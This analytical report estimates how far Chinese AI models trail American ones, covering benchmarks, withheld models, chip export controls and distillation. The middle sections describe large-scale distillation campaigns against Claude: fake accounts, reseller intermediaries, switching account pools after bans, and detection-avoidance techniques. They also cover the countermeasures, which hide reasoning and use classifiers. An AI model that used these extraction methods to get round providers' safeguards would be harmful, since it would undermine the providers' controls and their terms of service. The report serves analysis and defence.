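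Artificial Analysis generally puts Chinese models closer to the frontier than Epoch does. On its index, GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind when it came out in June. On Epoch's, the first American model to match it was Gemini 3 Pro, seven months earlier. For Kimi K3, scaling01 calculates a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's.

The choice of tasks explains much of this. According to scaling01, 58% of the Artificial Analysis index consists of coding and agent work, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools. Chinese models are strong in both areas. Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing efficient code for AI chips, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Epoch also estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results instead of setting the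 weights by hand, so its index is the better guide to general ability. A software company that wants help with everyday programming may learn more from Artificial Analysis, and for that company the Chinese lag is shorter.

Chinese experts also disagree about the gap. Zhang Yaqin, of Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap was two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since shrunk to two or three months. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, who used to head a state research academy, described Chinese models as comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. Zhang's estimate is close to the summer figure from the Artificial Analysis index and well below Epoch's.

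### From the summer to November 2026

Several measures moved in China's favour during the summer. Kimi K3 took first place on the Arena coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. It trailed Claude Fable 5 by five points on Epoch's index, whereas the best open models had trailed the frontier by an average of eight points in the first five months of the year.

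The gap on the Artificial Analysis index appeared to double between mid-June and late November, from nine points to 18. In June, Claude Fable 5 led GLM-5.2 by 60 to 51, according to yaroslavvb. By late November, Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 47, according to scores Ahmed reported.

The gap may not have doubled, because Artificial Analysis changed the index in between. Kimi K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 on the summer version, yet Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro scored four points less in November than GLM-5.2 had in June. Moonshot is very unlikely to have released a flagship worse than a model it had already beaten, so the revised index must be considerably harder.

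A harder test lowers scores and can also widen the gaps between them. In the earlier example, the same seven-month lag produced a gap of six points when the leader scored 94% and 19 points when the leader scored 50%. The revision could therefore account for all of the increase from nine points to 18. Converting 18 points into months would require knowing when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new version.

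Ahmed's gap of up to nine months is a projection. Epoch did measure a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October, but only for cyber abilities.

It is still plausible that the gap has really widened. Anthropic had replaced Fable 5 with stronger versions by November, and a nine-month lag would be no longer than the one for o3. But a comparison across two versions of an index is weak evidence that the gap has widened.

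### Models that companies hold back

Almost all of these estimates measure the lag from the date an American company releases a model to the public. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often have a model for months before releasing it, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Its writer therefore adds two months to Epoch's seven-month estimate. The two months are a personal estimate, and the right number will vary from model to model.

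Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, and selected organisations got the model on 7 April. Epoch has no score for it, but scaling01 estimated about 161 points (range 158 to 166) by converting results that Anthropic had published on its own version of the index. The first public model at that level was GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April. An analyst using only public releases would date this level of capability two months later than someone inside Anthropic would, although scaling01 warns that the February version may not have been the finished model.

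The date to count from depends on who is asking. For an ordinary customer abroad, the wait for a substitute starts at public release. For a foreign bank outside Project Glasswing, it starts on 7 April, when other organisations gained an ability that the bank lacked. For someone worried about what an AI company or its government could do in secret, the count starts in February. Including Mythos does not change the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 matches models from earlier in the year. The lag would change only if American companies had held those models back too.

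Withheld models can also make the gap appear to close and then reopen. In July scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained their next models and were delaying their release because of legal uncertainty over the models' cyber and weapons-related abilities. During such a delay, Chinese developers catch up with the best American models already released, and the lead jumps when the new ones come out. The narrower gap in the summer and the wider one in November are both consistent with this, which is a second reason, besides the revised index, not to read much into the change.

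### Tuning to known tests

Developers can train for a published benchmark, and if Chinese developers do this more than American ones, public tests will make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch believes this is likely, citing evidence that open-weight models do worse, relative to closed ones, on private benchmarks whose questions developers have not seen.

The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares results from separate sets of public and private benchmarks. Both show a similar trend, but the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that held in general, Epoch's four-month estimate of the lag for open models could be closer to eight months. The post also says private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by reaching Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. Doubling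 every estimate would therefore be too crude.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 notes, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. These results are good evidence that Kimi K3 is strong in the areas Moonshot selected, but they provide little information about its performance in other areas.

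Unusual tests are useful for measuring the gap because developers have less reason to prepare for them. Epoch used 60 photographs of partly built IKEA furniture to test models' visual and spatial reasoning. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones. That lag is longer than Epoch's average for open models on its general index and about the same as its average for Chinese models.

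Most of the known errors (lenient criteria for when a model has caught up, frontier models withheld from release, and tuning to benchmarks) make the gap look smaller than it is. A general lag of six to nine months is therefore easier to defend for 2026 than one of two or three months, though the lag may well be shorter for ordinary coding.

### Open, Chinese and non-American models

The best open-weight models in 2026 were Chinese, but "open" and "Chinese" are not interchangeable, though writers often treat them that way. Alibaba offers some of its models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as hosted services, and some American companies publish weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, though they score only 141 and 142 on Epoch's index, well below the best Chinese models of the same dates.

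The Chinese lag measures how long the US government can keep a capability from China, while the open-weight lag measures how long it can keep one from nearly everyone else. The second depends on open weights because a user in Brazil, for example, would still need Alibaba's permission to use one of its hosted models.

Models from other countries are much further behind. The best European model that Epoch had scored by the beginning of August 2026 was Mistral Medium 3.5, which the French company Mistral released in April. It scored 142.5 points, almost the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, so it was 16 months behind at release, though given the uncertainty in its score, the lag could be as short as a year. It was 19 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro and more than eight points behind Kimi K2.6, which also came out in April.

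Apart from Mistral's models, the most recent model in Epoch's list from outside the United States and China is Falcon 2 11B, a small model that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in May 2024. It scored 109, while GPT-4, released more than a year earlier, scored 126. Developers in other countries have released models since, but Epoch scores only models with enough benchmark results, so a model's absence from the list does not prove that it is weak. Google DeepMind, which Epoch classes as partly British in one of its datasets, does not give Britain its own supply of models, because an American company owns the Gemini models and must obey orders like the one Anthropic received in June.

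The lag of six or seven months therefore applies only to Chinese models. In the spring of 2026, a European government that wanted to rely on neither American nor Chinese developers would have had to use models roughly as capable as those OpenAI was selling at the end of 2024.

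## How capability spreads between laboratories and countries

Chinese developers have about a sixteenth of the compute of their American competitors, yet they match American models after six or seven months. One reason is that reaching a level of capability costs less once someone else has reached it. Besides using American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad, Chinese developers learn from American models, papers and people. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding close behind another.

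If Chinese developers progress mostly by learning from American models, American companies and the US government can lengthen China's lag by making those models harder to learn from. They can do much less if the progress comes mostly from Chinese research.

### Cheaper training helps both leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of the falling cost of training. Under the "access effect", more actors can afford to train a model to a given level. Under the "performance effect", each actor can train a better model with the same budget. The richest actors also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to reach new capabilities first even as older ones spread.

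If training a model to some level costs $100 million today, and the compute needed halves every eight months, a company with $10 million can afford that level after about 27 months. By then, $100 million buys ten times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as it does today, so a company with that budget can train a more capable model. The company with $10 million has reached the old level but is as far behind the frontier as before.

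For a task such as sorting invoices, the poorer company's model may soon be good enough to use instead. But in a contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender, the better model may keep its value however good the weaker one becomes.

The same ratio of budgets produces a shorter lag when both companies increase their spending. If budgets on both sides grow 3.5 times a year and methods improve at the same rate as before, effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and the company with a tenth of the money is only 12 months behind. In general:

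lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

This formula assumes that both sides know the same methods. In practice, a developer has to discover a method or learn it from somebody else.

### Research, publication and people

Chinese laboratories make discoveries of their own. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* ranks Chinese laboratories first in the world in research on efficiency. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan attributes the Chinese focus on efficiency partly to limited access to compute and capital.

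A published method can reach every laboratory on the day the paper appears, though implementing it takes longer. Even when a company publishes little, outsiders can often reconstruct what it did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

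Sometimes the most useful thing a laboratory learns from a competitor is that something can be done. After OpenAI introduced o1, several other laboratories, including DeepSeek, built their own reasoning models. AI Under Heaven cites a source who said that without the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. American companies cannot keep this kind of information secret once they sell a product.

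Researchers who change jobs can take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Some prominent researchers have moved from the United States to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. But Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at American institutions in 2025. She puts Chinese salaries at roughly an eighth of American ones and adds that China's shortage of compute leaves researchers less free to try out ideas. The study shows only that there was no mass return, because it does not cover people who arrived after 2019 and a single well-placed person can transfer a great deal of knowledge.

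### Buying data later and stealing secrets

Developers can also wait for the ingredients of a frontier model to get cheaper. American companies now use more than half of their compute for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. This training needs "environments", practice settings such as a software project with tests that show whether the model has fixed a bug.

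ChinaTalk reports that frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest environments and datasets, and that suppliers often sell the same material to more buyers at a much lower price some months later. A Chinese laboratory that waits can spend the savings on something else. Qian notes that Chinese laboratories still buy specialised training data because China's own industry for it is at an early stage. ChinaTalk's example of a later buyer paying a tenth of the price is hypothetical, so it is hard to say how many months this channel takes off the Chinese lag.

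Theft could be the fastest channel, because someone who copied a model's weights would have its full capability as soon as they could run it. To get the next model, they would have to steal that too or build on what they had. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which China steals algorithmic secrets and finished weights but remains three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks chips. This is a forecast and provides no evidence about how much theft has taken place.

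### How distillation works

American companies have spent heavily on protecting their models' weights. As CNAS (2026) points out, distillation gets around those defences because it requires only a model's answers. A laboratory sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the answers.

How much information the replies contain depends on what the company reveals. A final answer shows the student what to produce. The reasoning the teacher generates before answering is especially valuable because it shows how to reach that answer. When a model works as an agent, the customer can also see many of its actions, such as editing a file or running a test.

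American developers pay for a great deal of trial and error before a model reasons well, and a second model, called the student, can learn from the successful results. Hindustan Times cites a DeepSeek experiment in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, as many developers do. The technique worked well on a small student, but bringing a large model close to the frontier takes far more data.

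Distillation also saves the copier compute, because the teacher model's owner runs the chips that generate the data. The copier still needs chips to train the student model, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says the result depends on both the number of outputs the copier obtains and the compute it has for training. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has succeeded and published its weights, other developers can distil from that model without any American company noticing.

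### What Anthropic says it found

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges and focused on agentic coding. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) called Anthropic's report the most detailed of those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released about such campaigns. All three US companies consider the practice a breach of their terms of service.

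The numbers then rose sharply. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April through 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put Alibaba's total at over 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly three million a day. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic says Alibaba used the exchanges to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

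The September report covers seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic attributes more than 12 million exchanges with Claude over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Anthropic also says that Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as Kimi's, and kept the exchanges for training.

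Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories generally go through intermediaries that open accounts under false identities and resell the access. Some intermediaries also keep their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Banning one group of accounts often just moves the traffic to another. When Anthropic shut down one pool of accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second, where some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

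Outsiders cannot check most of this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject and wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal. But it is not the only source. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies that they said had been systematically mining American models since 2024. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* draws on Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe distilling leading models, in some cases with techniques for avoiding detection.

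According to Ahmed, several leading Chinese laboratories reject the claim that distillation is behind their progress, which is narrower than denying that they use it. In October, Anthropic accused Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose story The Straits Times published as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

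The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a laboratory gained from distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written about the February disclosures, accepts that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster but judges the effect of those campaigns to be "very mixed". Much distillation uses a model to clean up and refine data that the laboratory already has, and several models can do this. Anthropic replies, in effect, that its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

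### The Institute for Progress estimate

The best-known estimate of how many months distillation takes off China's lag comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. As ChinaTalk describes the method, IFP first compared the compute available to leading American and Chinese laboratories and found a 16-fold American advantage, even after counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. It used the historical relationship between compute and capability to convert this into a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining lag of 6.5 months is close to what Epoch AI and others measure.

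The formula given earlier reproduces the first step if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year:

12 × ln(16) / ln(13) = 12 × 2.77 / 2.56 ≈ 13 months

Thirteen-fold is a plausible rate. Woodward and Rogoyski cite growth in spending and improvement in methods that together give about ten-fold. Chips also improve, and if a dollar bought 30% more computation each year, the total would be about thirteen-fold.

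The second step also fits the formula. According to 80,000 Hours, IFP estimates that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That would cut the American advantage from 16-fold to fourfold, and the formula then gives a lead of 6.5 months. This agreement suggests that IFP also relates lead time to the logarithm of compute, although it may have calculated its figures with a more elaborate method.

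The answer depends heavily on the growth rate:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lead from a 16-fold advantage (months) | Lead if distillation is worth four times the chips (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| 10-fold | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 13-fold | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 20-fold | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| 30-fold | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Faster progress shortens the lead in months because the follower reaches any given level sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. A one-year lead implies tenfold yearly growth, and a two-year lead implies about threefold.

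One assumption could make the estimate too low, and another could make it too high. The first is that Chinese developers get every new method on the day Americans start using it. If they got each one six months late, the 13-month lead would become about 15 months. The second is that national totals reflect the difference between the largest training runs. They may exaggerate it, since a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one model while an American one serves hundreds of millions of customers. If the American advantage in those runs were only eightfold, the lead would be less than ten months.

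The match with the measured lag is also less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk's writer adds two months for models held back before release, which makes the lag 8.5 months. If compute alone would produce a lag of 13 months, distillation and everything else have shortened it by only 4.5. The writer still suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months, because Chinese developers also benefit from cheaper data, theft and news of promising techniques.

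Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months, so it could grow to up to about a year. The two estimates agree more on the proportion than on the number of months, and there is little direct evidence for either.

### What the countermeasures can stop

Anthropic and OpenAI tried to cut off distillation in the autumn of 2026. They hide their models' full reasoning, use automated classifiers to flag attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back to the service. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts and begun charging for requests it refuses because its systems identify them as distillation. According to Hindustan Times, the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue.

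Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the company's defenses have reduced the amount of harvested data by about 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning a model had produced in answer to an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.

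Anthropic's figure describes what real copiers got, but it covers only the copying that Anthropic detects. If some laboratories have found a method Anthropic can't detect, the true reduction is smaller. OpenAI controlled its test and knew about every attempt, but its attackers may have missed something that a determined laboratory would find. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

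Even a reduction of 90% may leave a useful amount. Applied to a campaign of Alibaba's size, it would leave about 15 million exchanges, almost as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. A reduction of 99% would leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. (This is only a rough comparison, because Anthropic measured the fall in tokens of reasoning, and exchanges differ in length and quality.)

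The defences also protect some abilities better than others. Hiding the reasoning works well for a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, since a student model learns very little from the number alone. It works less well for programming, because the customer needs to see the code and often the steps the model took to write it. A Chinese laboratory can run the code, keep what passes the tests and continue with its own reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Student models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly.

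A company can prevent others from distilling a model by not releasing it. In September Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. Restricting a model may therefore lengthen the lag as well as delay customers' access, because laboratories that are behind cannot train on its outputs. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance might hardly change. But this works only if no other company releases a model of similar ability, which a Chinese laboratory could distil instead.

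The countermeasures' effect on the lag will take time to appear. Laboratories keep the data they have already collected, and a lag can grow by at most one month per month, even if the follower stops improving. If distillation had ended completely in October 2026, the lag could not have grown from six and a half months to 13 before late April 2027. Ahmed's projected nine months is therefore about the most anyone could expect by the end of 2026.

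### The case for Chinese talent and efficiency

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that copying explains most Chinese advances. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, he writes, and about half of the world's AI researchers were born and educated there. He adds that laboratories everywhere distil one another's models. American developers can catch Chinese laboratories doing it because they host their leading models, whereas the developer of an open Chinese model cannot see who copies it. He also claims that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12 to 14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening chip controls, though most measurements show a considerably larger remaining gap.

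Graylin is right that the laboratories are highly capable, since a weak team could not turn millions of transcripts into a model close to the frontier. But the numbers he cites don't measure what Chinese companies can do. Many researchers born and educated in China work in the United States, where, according to Qian, they make up 35.7% of top AI researchers. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

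Efficiency is a more serious alternative to distillation as an explanation. In the formula, Chinese developers are 6.5 months behind instead of 13 because they do as well as if they had four times as many chips. The result is the same whether that factor of four comes from training on American models' outputs or from better engineering, so if Chinese laboratories use each chip four times as effectively, distillation isn't needed to explain the lag.

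ChinaTalk, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, sees little reason to expect laboratories with few chips to find better methods faster than those with many, because finding new methods takes experiments, which use compute. Chinese laboratories also tend to publish their methods, so when DeepSeek describes a way to save memory, American companies can adopt it and apply it to 16 times as much compute. An innovation reduces the lag only until the leader adopts it, so a fourfold efficiency advantage would have to come from skills or tricks that American companies have been unable to copy. Some of the advantage might come from such skills, because engineers who are short of chips have to tune their software to the ones they have, and companies with plenty of chips have less reason to.

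The Chinese model Kimi K3 does well on general tests and much worse on offensive cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as the reason, since Anthropic's filters block the most dangerous requests and data copied from its models would contain few replies to them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, of distilling Claude Fable. The test results are consistent with distillation, but a laboratory that concentrated on office work and programming could produce the same results. Anthropic and OpenAI also warn that a model distilled from harmless exchanges can still acquire cyber skills, so the missing replies explain the gap less completely.

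A distilled model can match or exceed the original at some tasks. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's cyber abilities. A laboratory can train a model on another model's outputs and then improve it through reinforcement learning, at least on tasks where a computer can check the result. Distillation and a laboratory's own research therefore partly complement each other, so its progress cannot be divided into a percentage due to each.

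Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that Chinese start-ups rely on distillation because they lack good data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can draw on data from their parent's other businesses. When the article appeared, Anthropic had not yet accused a large company of distilling Claude. The later allegations against Alibaba weaken the argument, since Alibaba has vast amounts of its own data and apparently still found Claude's outputs worth collecting.

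By contrast, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil other developers' models. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese technology blog LatePost gave a further reason, paraphrasing him as saying that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap and would make it difficult to overtake. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind. His admission is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, because it comes from a Chinese executive with no reason to flatter Anthropic. ByteDance has the money and staff to build models without distillation, so how far its next models trail those of its Chinese competitors will give a better idea of how much distillation helps.

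## Whether the American lead is structural or contingent

If distillation stopped, Chinese developers would still have their own research and a great many American chips, some bought, some smuggled and many rented abroad. How far behind they stay therefore depends partly on whether China's shortage of computing power would outlast a change of policy in the United States, China, or the allied countries that supply the chip industry.

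### Staying ahead and keeping others out

Suppose Chinese developers always match American models after six months. The United States would then always have the best models, and could keep that lead indefinitely, but it would have each new capability to itself for only six months.

A permanent lead is valuable in a contest, such as an intelligence agency's attempt to break into a defended network. It is much less valuable to a government that wants to keep terrorists from getting help with a biological weapon. The terrorists need only a model that is good enough to help them, and they may have one six months after American developers do.

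If tighter controls stretched the lag to 12 months, each capability would stay exclusive for twice as long, but not permanently. The period of exclusivity keeps growing only if the follower improves more slowly than the leader. A follower that is six months behind and improves at half the leader's speed needs 12 months to reach today's frontier. It needs 36 months to match the model that the leader will release a year from now, which means the new model's abilities stay exclusive for 24 months.

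### A test for structural control

American control is structural if, within the period considered, it would survive Washington enforcing its rules less strictly, American companies selling more widely, or other governments and companies choosing differently. It is contingent if any one of these changes would end it.

Whether the American lead is structural or contingent depends on the period considered. A chip factory takes years to build, so a shortage of factories can be structural until the end of 2028 and contingent over 15 years. Contingent control can also last a long time, because governments sometimes stick to a policy. Three successive American administrations have restricted China's access to advanced chips, though they have often changed the details.

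### What China cannot yet make

Chinese companies can design competitive AI hardware. Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements* describes Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a computing cluster that SemiAnalysis judged better than Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 on some metrics. But Huawei's cluster uses 384 chips to Nvidia's 72, and a company can make up for weaker chips this way only if it can get enough of them.

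Making the chips is much harder. The best factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and pattern the same layer several times to get finer detail, which causes more defects. Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis *Silent Saboteurs* cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had raised the usable share of Huawei's Ascend AI chips from 20% to 40%, which doubles the number of good chips from the same machines.

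SMIC had foreign help with those machines. American toolmakers had to withdraw their engineers from China's advanced production lines after October 2022, but the Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies service equipment already installed there. The companies argued that Chinese engineers would quickly replace theirs if they withdrew. Rhodium Group concluded that if the controls were meant to delay China, this gap was shortening the delay.

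AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly. The United States restricted its export to China in December 2024, in a rule that also covered more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024). The press had reported the plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile the memory. Even in 2026, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips used Chinese-made memory, 80,000 Hours reports, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The shortage could therefore worsen before it eases.

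Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This ratio can fall even while Huawei's output grows. For example, if Huawei's output rose by 50% while Nvidia's tripled, the ratio would halve.

Chinese developers that have the chips may still be unable to train a large model on them. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek and Z.ai have since worked with Huawei on better systems. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of Western systems.

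China's shortage of chip manufacturing capacity is mostly structural until the end of 2028. Selling China more finished chips would not give it the machines to make its own, and Beijing already spends heavily on the industry. But Washington relies on allies to maintain the shortage. A decision by the Netherlands to sell China EUV machines, or by South Korea to sell it memory freely, would matter more than US chip sales, though new machines would take time to produce chips in quantity. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* stresses that American dominance in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on equipment and materials that sometimes have only one supplier.

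### American chips in Chinese hands

A country without good chip factories can still use other countries' chips. By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours.

The formula used earlier for the Institute for Progress estimate gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If China lost two-thirds of its computing power, a 16-fold American advantage would become 48-fold. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, the lead from compute alone would rise from 13 months to 18:

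12 × ln(48) / ln(13) ≈ 18 months

If distillation is still equivalent to having four times as many chips, cutting off American chips would raise the lag from 6.5 months to nearly 12. This is an upper limit, because the US government can't switch off chips that are already in China, and the estimate assumes that American companies keep increasing their spending.

The US government loosened its export rules in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security began considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming denial. One condition limited sales to China to half the number shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips,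 and the government never allowed sales of the Blackwell generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Beijing then restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In August it began admitting some case by case, but each company had to keep most of its American-approved allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, enough for six clusters of the size Woodward and Rogoyski describe as usual at the frontier, although the chips are older. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China that month without saying why.

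Part of China's shortage is therefore Beijing's choice, and Beijing could relieve it quickly by letting those chips in. The episode also weakens the argument that America can keep China dependent by selling it chips, because Beijing turned down much of what Washington had approved.

**Smuggling.** Anthropic notes that American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips to China. 80,000 Hours describes another network that replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Foreign governments can make smuggling much harder. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. But some of the servers may have stayed in Malaysia, where Chinese companies could rent them.

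**Rental** is the largest of the three channels, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented computing power is in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

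Until November 2026, companies generally believed such rentals were legal. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS now contends its rules had prohibited them since 2023. BIS's announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the new rule, which WilmerHale takes as evidence that the government was split over whether to issue it.

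The United States has also given up controls in trade negotiations with China. In November 2025 BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule for a year (Hill 2025, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule*). The rule had extended licence requirements to companies at least half owned by firms on certain American blacklists. Control over finished chips is clearly contingent, because Washington, Beijing and the countries that host data centres can each change it within months.

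### The enforcement of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, American companies strengthened their defences against distillation at nearly the same time as BIS restricted the rental of chips abroad. If Chinese models then arrived late, this would be a kind of natural experiment on the effects of such restrictions.

The investigation of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows how slow enforcement had been. In 2024 the Commerce Department began looking into possible diversion of chips to China, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials in June, when Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept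 receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed.

Megaspeed says it complies with the law, and the authorities had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. The case therefore doesn't establish whether any chips reached China, or how many. But an investigation can evidently last about two years without a public result. Moonshot released three major models in the 12 months to July 2026, so a developer could train and release several models during an investigation of that length.

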